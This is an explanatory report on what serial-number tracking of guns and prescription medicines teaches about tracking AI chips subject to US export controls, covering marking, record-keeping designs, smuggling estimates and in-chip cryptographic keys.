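# What the tracking of guns and prescription drugs by serial number teaches about tracking AI chips

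## What tracking by serial number is meant to do

Tracking by serial number is a way to follow goods after they leave the factory. The maker puts a unique number on each item, the firms that handle the item record the number, and an official can later use those records to learn where it went. The United States has used this method for guns since 1968, and the United States and the European Union extended it to packages of prescription medicine in the 2010s. Governments now want something similar for AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers have kept bringing them in.

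A school that lends laptops to its pupils needs all the same parts. *Marking* is gluing a numbered tag to each laptop. *Record-keeping* is writing down which pupil takes which number, and correcting the list when a laptop changes hands. *Tracking* is following a laptop forward to know its present holder or place, so the school is tracking laptop 214 if the clerk can look it up today and say who has it. *Tracing* is working backward. If laptop 214 turns up under a bus seat, the clerk reads the tag and goes back through the list to the last pupil who signed for it. That pupil may have sold the laptop to a stranger months ago, and the sale would be *diversion*, the movement of a legally made item to a person, use or place the law does not allow.

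The clerk's list can help with four jobs that people who argue about tracking schemes often confuse: locating a laptop, identifying who let it go, noticing that laptops are missing, and deterring pupils from letting them go. Locating laptop 214 right now takes fresh information, perhaps a pupil's reply to a message, because the list records only where the laptop should be. Identifying who let it go takes an old record and usually the laptop itself, since somebody has to read the tag. The clerk can notice that laptops are missing by counting them every June and comparing the count with the list, without knowing who took them. Deterrence depends on how likely pupils think they are to be caught and on what the school does to those it catches.

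A school with a perfect list of who has each laptop can trace any laptop that turns up, but without a count in June it may never learn that forty are missing. If it counts the laptops but doesn't record who has them, it will know that forty are missing but not whom to ask.

### Guns and medicines

US gun tracing mainly identifies who passed a gun on. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires manufacturers and importers to put a serial number on the frame or receiver (the body) of each firearm, and requires licensed dealers to record every gun they acquire and sell. When police recover a gun in a criminal investigation, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) follows those records from the maker to the first retail purchaser, as ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) describes. That buyer is often the last one on record, and the gun may have changed hands privately several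 times since.

The medicine schemes address goods moving in the opposite direction, into the legal trade. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 aims to keep counterfeit, stolen and contaminated drugs away from patients. It requires manufacturers to print a unique identifier on each package of prescription medicine, and manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies to pass records along with it. Under the EU's Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011, whose rules for individual packs took effect in 2019, manufacturers load each pack's number into a database and the pharmacist checks the pack against it before dispensing. The European scheme is mainly meant to detect suspect packs, and it raises an alert when a number is missing from the database or another pharmacy has already marked it as dispensed.

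### Why the United States restricts AI chips

An AI chip does a very large number of simple multiplications at once, and these make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and most are designed by the American company Nvidia. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts Nvidia's market share at 80 to 95 percent. Data centers usually buy the chips inside servers, typically eight to a server.

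Governments treat AI chips as strategic goods because they want a geopolitical and technological lead over other countries, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, began limiting China's access in October 2022. Grunewald and Fist say the intended targets are state-backed military and intelligence projects, but the controls also hold back ordinary Chinese AI developers. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans and had never been money. In mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as good for AI training as the best one that exporters could legally send to China, and two or three times as good as the best Chinese design. This gap also makes smuggling profitable.

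The rules that separate a legal sale from diversion keep changing. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. In April 2025 it began to require a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July the government dropped that restriction. In December 2025 it allowed sales of the stronger H200. The ostensible aim was to keep Chinese firms on American hardware, though Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that the sales have slowed China's push to build its own. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. That same month BIS tightened the rules by imposing license requirements on chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The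 Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. A serial number alone therefore shows little about whether a chip was diverted, since an H20 shipped to China without a license was legal in March 2025 but illegal in May.

Knowing a chip's location is also not enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates checks on a chip's location from checks on who gets access to its computing power and what they use it for. Chinese companies can rent time on servers in Southeast Asia without moving any hardware, so even a perfect location check would show nothing wrong. Grunewald, writing days before the November rules came out, called such rentals generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

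### From the designer to the end user

A chip changes hands many times before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it and pays a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make it. A server maker such as Supermicro or Dell buys the chip and builds it into a server. The server goes to a distributor, perhaps then to one or more resellers, and finally to the end user, the firm that the export paperwork names as the user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each of these transactions creates an opportunity for smuggling. He added that US law enforcement has a much harder time detecting a diversion or intervening because the factories are abroad.

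Sellers far up the supply chain often don't know who ends up with the goods, and Grunewald and Fist argue that the law gives them a reason not to find out. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a willful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

Accurate records can fail to show where chips end up, as in one order that the news site The Information reconstructed and Grunewald and Fist retell. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 Nvidia H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company, and the chips went to a rented data center in Malaysia, then on to China some weeks later. Every seller in that chain could have correctly recorded the serial numbers and the Malaysian buyer's name and address, and a trace would still have ended at the shell company, which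 existed only to be named as the buyer.

Tracing also has to start with a recovered item. American police recover guns, and Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military hardware, which let outside researchers work out how Western chips had reached Russia. Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has a comparable reason to look for chips. The job that gun tracing does best therefore depends on recovery, which seldom happens with chips, so proposals for chips rely much more on locating them and noticing when they are missing.

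Deterrence is currently weak. The same paper estimates that the profits from three smuggling cases reported in 2024 were more than twice the $55 million that BIS had for export enforcement that year. Feldgoise expects that checking chips' locations would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter.

### How many chips reach China illegally

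The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI. Its median estimate is that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the upper end would be most of it.

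An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second. Older chips count for less than one and newer chips for more. In Epoch AI's case list, 400 A100s count as 126 H100-equivalents, while the roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro indictment, about half of them newer B200s, count as 141,000. The number of physical chips matters more for designing a serial-number scheme, and Epoch AI's median estimate of that number is 466,000, with an interval from 211,000 to about 1.1 million.

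Epoch AI estimates its total in two ways. One starts with chips diverted from legitimate channels. Its researchers listed every case from 2024 and 2025 that they could find in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted this figure down for false or overstated allegations and up for smuggling that nobody caught.

The upward correction does most of the damage to precision. If *A* is the computing power that the known cases really brought to China, and *d* is the share of all diversion that comes to light, the total is *A* ÷ *d*. A crude version of the sum is easy to do. Count the two largest cases, the Supermicro servers and the chips that Nvidia could not find at the cloud company Megaspeed, at the middle of the range Epoch AI allows for each, and take a fifth off the whole list for inaccurate reporting. About 150,000 H100-equivalents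 remain. The total then depends on *d*:

| Share of diversion detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 190,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The full simulation of the diversion side gives a median of about 530,000, close to the result of the crude division, and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured *d* for chips. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25 percent and a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent (a note to the same report has 10 to 60), based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). The argument for assuming a higher rate than for, say, drug smuggling is that catching a repeat offender once also exposes the earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but it's an analogy. More indictments wouldn't necessarily help to estimate *d*, since a new case could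 mean that smuggling is larger than people thought or that investigators have become better at finding it. A routine count of exported chips would help a good deal.

The resale estimate is based on dealers in China, who can legally sell these chips and who advertise. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies a range of sellers (38 to 150 for that year) by a range of yearly sales per seller (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then scales the result up to include buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an even wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The headline figure combines the resale and diversion estimates, with more weight on diversion.

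The overlap between the two sides is reassuring, but it would be more reassuring if they were independent. Both rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations, and several brokers appear in both lists.

The resale method comes largely from Grunewald and Fist, who made the best-known earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their median for 2024 alone was about 140,000 chips, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modeled two routes, according to CNAS's summary of the paper (2025). In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the second, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk from server makers and sending part of the stock on to China. As a separate check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers'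 claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though some of the listings were probably fake.

The two estimates of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 are close, with Epoch AI's at 169,000. Epoch AI's estimate of those chips' computing power is higher, at 159,000 H100-equivalents against 103,000 in the CNAS model, because it assumes that fewer of them were old A100s. Most of the smuggling in Epoch AI's total took place in 2025, which the CNAS model did not cover. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled that year, with the computing power of 480,000 H100s, and that many were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

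Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on reporters or prosecutors. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At the price per chip implied by the Supermicro case, the gap would equal about 100,000 chips. Trade statistics from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of those servers may have held no AI chips, so this is only weak evidence of a large flow of chips through Malaysia.

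Evidence since April is mixed. Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of the Megaspeed chips, which, if true, would remove one of the two largest diversion cases. But Grunewald cites a report that a single alleged broker helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be half of Epoch AI's median count, although nobody has established how far these shipments overlap with cases already on the list.

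## Marking each item so that the mark stays with it

A tracking scheme works only if the number on each object continues to match the number in the records. If a school that lends laptops glues its tags to the carrying cases, its records could be wrong within a week, because pupils swap cases. A tag on the lid is better, but it is lost if a repair shop replaces the lid. A number on the main circuit board would last as long as the computer, but a clerk would have to open the computer to read it.

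The harm from a failed mark depends on whether it was removed, moved or copied. If a pupil peels the tag off a school laptop, the missing tag at least looks suspicious. Moving the tag to another laptop is worse, because whoever checks it reads a valid number from the wrong machine. If the tag is copied, two laptops share a number, and neither looks wrong until someone compares them. Police who recover guns mostly deal with removed marks, while drug regulators mostly deal with copied ones. AI chips are vulnerable to all three, but their makers can also use a kind of mark that can't be put on a gun or a pill.

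### The serial number on a gun

Owners can replace almost every part of a gun, so US law treats the frame of a pistol or the receiver of a rifle as the gun itself and requires the serial number there. ATF regulations require the number to be at least three thousandths of an inch deep so that it doesn't wear away. The maker must also mark its name, the caliber and any model name, and an importer must add its own name and the country of origin.

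Those other markings matter because two makers can use the same serial number. Police also often get these markings wrong. ATF estimates that about 30 percent of guns in trace requests are initially misidentified, although its staff can resolve most of the discrepancies.

The part that must carry the serial number is hard to define. Until 2022, ATF defined a gun's receiver as the part that housed the hammer, the bolt and the firing mechanism. In an AR-15 rifle those components are split between two pieces, and a few judges concluded that the piece with the serial number was not legally a receiver. ATF then rewrote the definition. Chips have a similar problem, because designs change faster than rules do. Nvidia's B200 has two pieces of processor silicon in one package, and Nvidia now sells racks with 72 such packages as well as servers with eight. A rule that requires a number on "each chip"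 or "each server" has to define those terms.

Some people grind or scratch the number off. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) counts 48,601 traces between 2017 and 2021 that failed because the serial number was partial, incomplete or obliterated. That is 2.5 percent of the 1.9 million guns that police submitted. The share of guns with damaged numbers must be higher, since a gun whose number an examiner restored would normally be counted as a successful trace.

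Laboratories can sometimes restore a serial number that has been ground off, because stamping a number into metal also deforms the metal underneath, and grinding may leave some of that deformation. Often they recover only part of the number. ATF's Obliterated Serial Number Program helps police identify guns from partly erased or partly restored numbers, with the maker, model and caliber helping to narrow the search. ATF also uses the results to look for trafficking patterns, according to its *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025).

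Possessing a gun with an obliterated serial number is also a federal crime, so police can act on a missing mark even when they never learn where the gun came from. A similar rule could easily be added to a chip-tracking scheme, though it would only help in countries willing to enforce it.

### Guns that never had a number

Some guns have no serial number to damage. Americans may generally make guns for their own use without marking them, and in the 2010s companies began to sell kits with a nearly finished frame that the buyer completed at home. The sellers treated the unfinished frame as ordinary plastic or metal, so they put no number on it and ran no background check. Police call these guns ghost guns. ATF's term, "privately made firearms", also covers 3D-printed guns.

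Police submitted 1,629 suspected privately made guns to ATF in 2017, 19,273 in 2021 and 27,490 in 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*. The total for 2017 through 2023 is 92,702. Submitting one seldom leads to a buyer, because the vast majority have no marking that leads back to a licensed dealer. When ATF uses the word "trace" for these guns, it mostly means that it logs the recovery.

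ATF believes the total is probably much too low, because many police departments recover such guns without reporting them, and the United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies to train. Some of the growth comes from better reporting, since ATF did not tell police how to submit these guns until September 2020. The total also includes items that are not guns. About one in eight of those logged from 2019 to 2023 was a conversion device, a small part that makes a semi-automatic weapon fire like a machine gun.

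Even so, missing numbers had become a bigger problem than damaged ones by the end of this period. From 2017 to 2021, an average of just under 10,000 traces a year failed because of a damaged number. In 2021, police sent ATF about twice that many guns that had probably never had a proper number.

Some home-made guns have markings, which can cause more trouble than a blank frame. The marking may be a counterfeit, a duplicate of a real serial number, or digits on another part that only look like a serial number. ATF warns that officers can mistake such a mark for a genuine one and follow a false lead.

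ATF responded with a rule, in force since August 2022, that treats many kits and partly finished frames as firearms. Their sellers need a license and have to put serial numbers on them, keep records and run background checks on buyers. Licensed dealers who take in a home-made gun also have to mark and record it.

The rule has been in litigation for most of the time since it was issued. On March 26, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The challengers had argued that the Gun Control Act did not cover ghost guns, but Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that it covered at least some of the kits (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that the justices left room for challenges over particular products.

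They also left the constitutional questions open. In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, found that the rule violates the right to bear arms and is too vague, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). His order protects one manufacturer, Defense Distributed, and the members of a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, and it covers only some of the company's products. The vagueness finding is the part most relevant to anyone drafting a marking rule. ATF weighs eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense, to decide whether someone could "readily" finish a part. O'Connor held that this leaves people guessing about when a part becomes a firearm, according to the technology news site TechSpot (2026).

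The national count of unmarked guns rose by 41 percent in 2022 and by less than 1 percent in 2023, the first full year under the rule. The Trace (2025), a news outlet that covers gun violence, called that the smallest rise in seven years. It also found that at least four of 12 online retailers known for selling kits were still selling them. The Trace (2024) reported that recoveries of unmarked guns in California fell more than 23 percent between their 2021 peak and 2023, much faster than recoveries of other crime guns. Baltimore police recovered more than 500 unmarked guns in 2022 and 309 in 2024, according to ABC News.

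Some of the credit belongs to California and other states, which passed their own laws in the same years, and to the cities that sued the largest kit maker, Polymer80. Recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell 43 percent between 2022 and 2024 in figures that Everytown (2025), a gun control group, collected from US cities. The same report found that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose nearly 1,000 percent in five years across 20 cities, presumably from a very low base.

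The most recent figures are from New York, where police seized 199 ghost guns in 2026 up to August 10, compared with 168 in the same part of 2025 and 304 in 2024 (Kriegstein, 2026, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*). Ghost guns made up about 6 percent of all guns seized. The police department credits enforcement, lawsuits and new laws for the fall since 2024, but says it is still seeing more 3D-printed guns.

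This evidence doesn't justify giving the federal rule sole credit, but it is plausible that requiring serial numbers works on companies that sell gun kits and does little about people who 3D-print guns.

 

Very little of this problem carries over to AI chips. Nobody can make an H100 at home, and TSMC makes nearly all of the chips that the export rules cover. A duty to mark every chip would fall on a few companies that already number their products.

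### Codes and seals on medicine packages

A pill is too small and too cheap to number, so drug laws require a serial number on the package instead. American packages carry a square barcode containing a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, and EU packs carry much the same information. The EU rules also require manufacturers to randomize serial numbers so that the chance of guessing a valid one is below one in 10,000. A counterfeiter who wants a number that will pass a check is therefore better off copying a real one than guessing.

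The code identifies the box, but somebody could still open a genuine box and change its contents. The EU therefore also requires a device that shows whether anyone has opened the pack, such as a seal that tears or a glued flap. The American law of 2013 has no such requirement for prescription drugs. US rules have required tamper-evident packaging for most over-the-counter medicines since 1982, when somebody killed seven people around Chicago by putting cyanide into Tylenol capsules.

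The serial number on a package can't identify a pill once the pill has been taken out. American pharmacists routinely count pills from a large stock bottle into a small vial for the patient, and the serial number stays on the bottle. Most pills have letters or numbers pressed into them, but these are the same on every pill of a given product, and counterfeiters copy them. Many fake oxycodone tablets that contain fentanyl have the same imprint as a legitimate 30-milligram tablet.

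The best-known test of the European codes came in October 2023, when the European Medicines Agency (EMA) warned about falsified pens of Ozempic, a diabetes drug that many people were buying to lose weight. The pens had German labels, came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany, and had turned up at wholesalers in the EU and the United Kingdom. Their boxes had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs, so reading the numbers would not have revealed the fakes. They were exposed when wholesalers scanned the packs and the EU-wide database showed the serial numbers as inactive. EMA said it had no evidence that legal pharmacies had dispensed any of the pens.

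The lookup worked because a number goes inactive once its pack leaves legal trade, so a copy checked after that fails. If a copy were checked before the original, it would pass, and the alert would come when somebody scanned the genuine pack, by which time a patient might have the fake. The fake pens also looked different from real ones, which gave inspectors a second way to identify them.

### Labels and serial numbers on AI chips

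An AI chip usually reaches its user with several marks on or around it. The shipping box has a label, the server case has a serial number, and the circuit board holding each chip has its own serial number. Recent Nvidia chips also have a secret key inside the silicon. These marks identify different things, so it matters a good deal which one goes into the records.

The label on the box is the weakest mark, as a case announced by the US Justice Department in December 2025 shows. In *Operation Gatekeeper*, prosecutors alleged that the owner of a New York technology company and others had obtained Nvidia chips through middlemen and straw purchasers, who hide that they are buying for someone else. The chips went to US warehouses, where workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name SANDKYAN, which prosecutors believe to be a made-up company, and the export papers described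 the goods as generic computer parts. In a connected case, a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

A new label can fool a freight handler or customs officer who reads only the outside of a package. It doesn't change the key inside the chip, and the board's serial number also survives unless somebody removes it. But a customs officer can't easily check either one, because the serial number is inside the packaging and reading the key requires a running machine. If the allegations are true, relabelling was worth the trouble because the label is both the easiest mark to change and the one that people along the route look at.

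The number on the server's case lasts longer, but it identifies only the case. In most eight-chip servers, each chip's board plugs into a larger shared board, and technicians swap boards when one fails. After a few years of ordinary repairs, a record that lists eight particular chips under one server number may be wrong even if no one has broken the law. A dishonest owner could also sell the boards and keep the numbered case. Serial stickers can also be moved without the server, and they figure in the Supermicro indictment.

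A medicine box has the same weakness, which the EU addressed with a seal. Seals would work badly on servers. A pharmacist opens a pack once, at the end of the supply chain, but a data center has to open its servers for repairs, so a broken seal would soon be weak evidence of tampering.

Recording the number on each chip's board solves most of this but requires about eight times as many entries. Nvidia's documentation for its management software lists a board serial number that matches the one printed on the board, and a separate chip identifier that isn't printed on any label. An operator can therefore collect the numbers from running servers without opening them. But software can report false numbers, and a repair shop can move a processor from a damaged board to another one.

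| Mark | What it identifies | When a chip moves to another server |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the shipping box | A carton or shipment | The label stays with the box |
| Serial number on the server's case | The case, and what it held at the factory | The number stays with the old server |
| Serial number on the chip's board | The board | The number moves with the board |
| Key inside the chip | The chip | The key moves with the chip, even to a new board |

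### A secret key inside the chip

Anyone who has read a serial number can copy it onto another item. A secret key stored in a chip is harder to copy because the chip can prove it has the key without revealing it. Nvidia gives each H100 a secret number, the private key, during manufacturing, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. To check a chip, a computer sends it a random number. The chip signs that number with its private key, and the computer verifies the signature with the public key. The random number is different each time, so old replies can't be reused. Proposals for checking a chip's location over the internet rely on these signed replies.

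Other chipmakers use similar keys to prove that a part is genuine. Infineon, a German company, puts one into its chips at the factory, according to Erik Wood, who works on product security there and was quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The buyer must get a certificate online before it can take control of the chip's security settings, and then checks the chip's memory for anything that shouldn't be there. Wood said the buyer can be sure that nobody compromised the chip on the way, even without seeing the paper trail.

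Infineon had also looked in 2020 at building in location tracking, with the final programming done in a secure room, but dropped the idea because it would have raised the price of a microcontroller from $2 to $5. Cost is a much weaker objection for AI chips. The H100s that went through the Malaysian shell company were priced at about $50,000 each, so spending even a few hundred dollars to give each chip a better identity would barely affect the price.

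A key can be checked only when the chip is switched on and able to reply, so warehouses and customs officers will still read labels on crated chips. Someone with the right laboratory equipment might also extract a key. Maarten Bron of Keysight, a test equipment company, told Semiconductor Engineering that identifiers taken from one processor could in theory let another pass for it. He was thinking particularly of hardware that data centers throw out. Scrapped chips could supply genuine identities, much as used Ozempic boxes could supply genuine codes. A tracking scheme would need to retire a chip's identity when the chip is scrapped, as the European system retires a pack's number.

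The harder difference from medicine is that people who hold smuggled chips don't want them checked. Pharmacists scan boxes to avoid selling fakes, but the buyer of a smuggled chip already knows that it is real. Scott Best of Rambus, a company that designs security hardware for chips, said in the same article that buyers of diverted chips don't much care about traceability and are happy to run them in a private data center. A key can prove a chip's identity, but only if someone can query the chip, and the owner has every reason to block the response.

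Officials also need to be able to trace the key to a buyer. Nvidia knows which keys it put into which chips, the server maker knows which boards went into which case, and the distributor's invoice may list only the cases. Unless those records are linked, an official who authenticates a chip would learn little more than that Nvidia made it.

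## Recording each change of hands

Anyone who reads a chip's serial number or checks its key still has to look up the chip in some record. This works only if every firm that passed the chip along recorded who got it next, and if officials can get those records. Governments have arranged this for guns and medicines in four different ways.

The school that lends laptops could record each change of hands in any of these four ways. Each teacher could keep a notebook of the laptops that enter and leave one classroom. The school office could keep a single list and update it whenever a laptop moves. Each pupil who passes a laptop on could hand over a note with its number, and both pupils could keep a copy. Or the office could record only when each laptop arrives and when a pupil takes it home for good.

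| Design | Who holds the records | What a query takes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer records (US guns) | Each manufacturer, wholesaler and shop, and ATF after a dealer closes | A request to each firm in turn | At the first private sale, or where a dealer's records are missing |
| Central registry (guns in EU countries) | A government agency | One lookup | Where a holder doesn't report a sale, or a clerk enters it wrongly |
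| Data passed between trading partners (US medicines) | Each firm, for its own purchases and sales | A request to each firm in turn, by computer | Where one firm can't send or receive the data |
| Check-in and check-out (EU medicines) | A shared database that manufacturers pay for | One scan | Between the two scans, when the pack's holders go unrecorded |

### Gun dealers keep their own books

The United States uses the notebook method for guns. Every licensed manufacturer, importer, wholesaler and shop keeps a book recording each gun that comes in or goes out. An incoming entry gives the gun's maker, model, serial number, type and caliber, the date, and the supplier. An outgoing entry gives the date and the buyer's name and address, or the license number if the buyer is another dealer. A retail customer also fills in federal Form 4473, which stays at the shop.

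ATF has no copy of most of these records, so it has to ask for them. When police send in a gun's description, staff at the National Tracing Center check it for mistakes and look for a match in the few files ATF holds. If they find none, they contact the manufacturer, which looks up the serial number and names the wholesaler. The wholesaler names the shop, and the shop finds the form. Since 1994 the law has required each firm to answer within 24 hours. Between 2000 and 2021, ATF dealt with 13,210 manufacturers and importers and 231,066 dealers in this way. Refusals are rare. ATF can order a dealer that ignores trace requests to send in three years of records, but it hasn't issued such an order since 2002.

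Congress chose this arrangement deliberately. President Lyndon Johnson asked for a national gun register in 1968, and Congress left it out of the Gun Control Act. Opponents feared that the government could one day use a list of owners to confiscate their guns. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 then barred ATF from making dealers send their records to a government office and from setting up any system for registering guns, gun owners or sales. Since 2003, Congress has also restricted access to trace data to law enforcement. In 2012 it permanently banned ATF from spending money to consolidate or centralize dealers' records.

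As a result, officials who have a gun can usually find its first buyer, but they have no federal list of a suspected buyer's guns to search. They also can't compare all the guns sold with all the guns accounted for, the kind of comparison the school would use to notice its forty missing laptops.

The law does let ATF collect one large set of records, those of dealers that go out of business. These dealers have 30 days to send their books to the tracing center, and ATF received 647 million pages this way between 2004 and 2021. Staff turn the pages into digital images that they can't search by buyer's name. To answer a trace request, they find the closed dealer's file and look through it for the gun's entry.

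Guns last for decades, and many of the shops that sold them close in that time, so tracing now depends heavily on closed dealers' records. ATF used these records to complete 46 percent of the 1,276,796 trace requests it received in 2022 and 2023, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. That figure understates their importance because the total includes requests that nobody could complete. In 2021, ATF used them to complete 44 percent of all requests but 53 percent of the successful ones.

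Gun dealers that closed sent ATF 4.7 million pages of records in 2004 and 65 million in 2021. Since 2014, ATF has not had the staff and money to process these records as they arrive. The backlog of unprocessed records, which are hard to use, grew from 9.9 million pages in 2014 to 66 million in 2018 and was still 47 million at the end of 2021.

Other records never existed because the guns were made before the 1968 law required dealers to keep them. Police asked ATF to trace 457,958 such guns between 2000 and 2021. Their share of requests fell from almost 12 percent in 2000 to about 3 percent in 2021 as they wore out or left circulation. A chip registry would also start with many unrecorded chips, including the hundreds of thousands already smuggled into China, though chips go out of date much faster than guns.

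ATF can trace a gun faster when it is listed in one of the agency's few central files. Dealers must report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days. Those reports covered 1.5 million guns in 2021, and ATF used them to complete 7 percent of that year's trace requests without asking each firm in the chain. ATF's policy is to delete the buyers' names after two years unless a trace has linked them to an investigation.

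A chip scheme that relied on each reseller's own records would be weaker than the American gun system. Gun shops can lose their licenses, and they are in the same country as ATF. A shell company like the one in the Malaysian case could close within weeks, and its owners probably wouldn't send their records to the US government.

### One central list

EU law requires each member state to keep a computerized register of guns and their holders. Germany has had a national one since 2013. A police officer can find a gun's registered holder with one lookup, and can also search for the guns a particular person holds. But every owner has to report each sale. Canada scrapped its register of rifles and shotguns in 2012 after years of argument over its cost and usefulness.

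Even a willing government can fill a central list with bad data, as happened with weapons the United States gave to Afghanistan. The Defense Department had supplied Afghan forces with more than 465,000 small arms by late 2013, and Congress had ordered it to register and monitor them. SIGAR, the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, examined the records in *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014).

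The US military entered each weapon's serial number into one database before shipment. When the weapon reached Afghanistan, other staff entered the number into a second, unlinked database and then checked every serial number at the depot. Of the 474,823 serial numbers in the second database, 203,888 (43 percent) had missing information, duplicate entries or both. More than 24,000 serial numbers appeared two or three times, and about 50,000 had no shipping or receiving date.

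Records were worse after the weapons changed hands. The Afghan army used off-the-shelf inventory software that did not record serial numbers, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *U.S. loses track of weapons shipped to Afghanistan*. The Afghan police had no standard system and relied on paper, handwriting and some spreadsheets. At the army's central depot, auditors found that 551 weapons in the property book did not match a physical count. At two other sites, they couldn't get a complete inventory list to count against.

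The 43 percent is a share of records, and it doesn't mean that 43 percent of the weapons were lost. Someone could have received and stored a rifle correctly while its database entry lacked a date. But this should have been an easy case for a registry, because there was one supplier, staff checked every number on arrival, and the people typing the numbers had no motive to falsify them. Many of the errors came from entering the same data by hand into two unconnected systems. The Defense Department accepted SIGAR's recommendation to reconcile the two.

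The same problem would arise if Nvidia sent BIS a list of board serial numbers and the server makers sent a list of case serial numbers.

### American medicines carry their data with them

US law requires the seller of a prescription medicine to send the buyer a record of each sale. The record lists the product, its lot and serial numbers, the date and the names of both firms, and includes a statement that the seller is authorized to trade and did not knowingly ship a fake. Both firms keep a copy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no central database of these sales, so to trace a package's full route it must ask each company in turn, much as ATF does for guns.

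Drug sellers once had to pass along a history of all earlier sales, which criminals sometimes forged. That duty ended in November 2023, when the system was meant to become fully electronic. Each firm now keeps records only of whom it bought from and whom it sold to.

The switch to electronic records has taken much longer than Congress planned. The law of November 2013 gave the industry ten years. In August 2023, three months before the deadline, FDA announced that it would in effect hold off enforcing it for one more year, which it called a stabilization period. In June 2024 it gave small pharmacies two further years, to November 27, 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules*. (RAPS is an association of regulatory professionals.)

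The larger firms weren't ready either. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Exemptions from November 27, 2024 Compliance Deadline* reports that FDA granted them further exemptions in October 2024 because companies across the supply chain had warned that full compliance would delay deliveries of medicine. The exemptions covered firms that had connected their systems to those of their direct trading partners and, according to FDA, firms that had documented their attempts but could not connect with every partner.

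| FDA's decision | Who got more time | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | All firms | November 27, 2024 |
| June 2024 | Small pharmacies | November 27, 2026 |
| October 2024 | Manufacturers that had begun connecting | May 27, 2025 |
| October 2024 | Wholesalers that had begun connecting | August 27, 2025 |
| October 2024 | Larger pharmacies that had begun connecting | November 27, 2025 |
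| August 2026 | Small pharmacies | November 27, 2027 |

On August 6, 2026, FDA moved the November 2026 deadline for small pharmacies back a year. *A Refill on Relief*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says that the exemption applies automatically to any pharmacy whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. It also lets the pharmacy's suppliers keep using their current methods when they deal with it. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* explains that the agency needs the time to finish an assessment of small pharmacies, publish it for comment and hold a public meeting.

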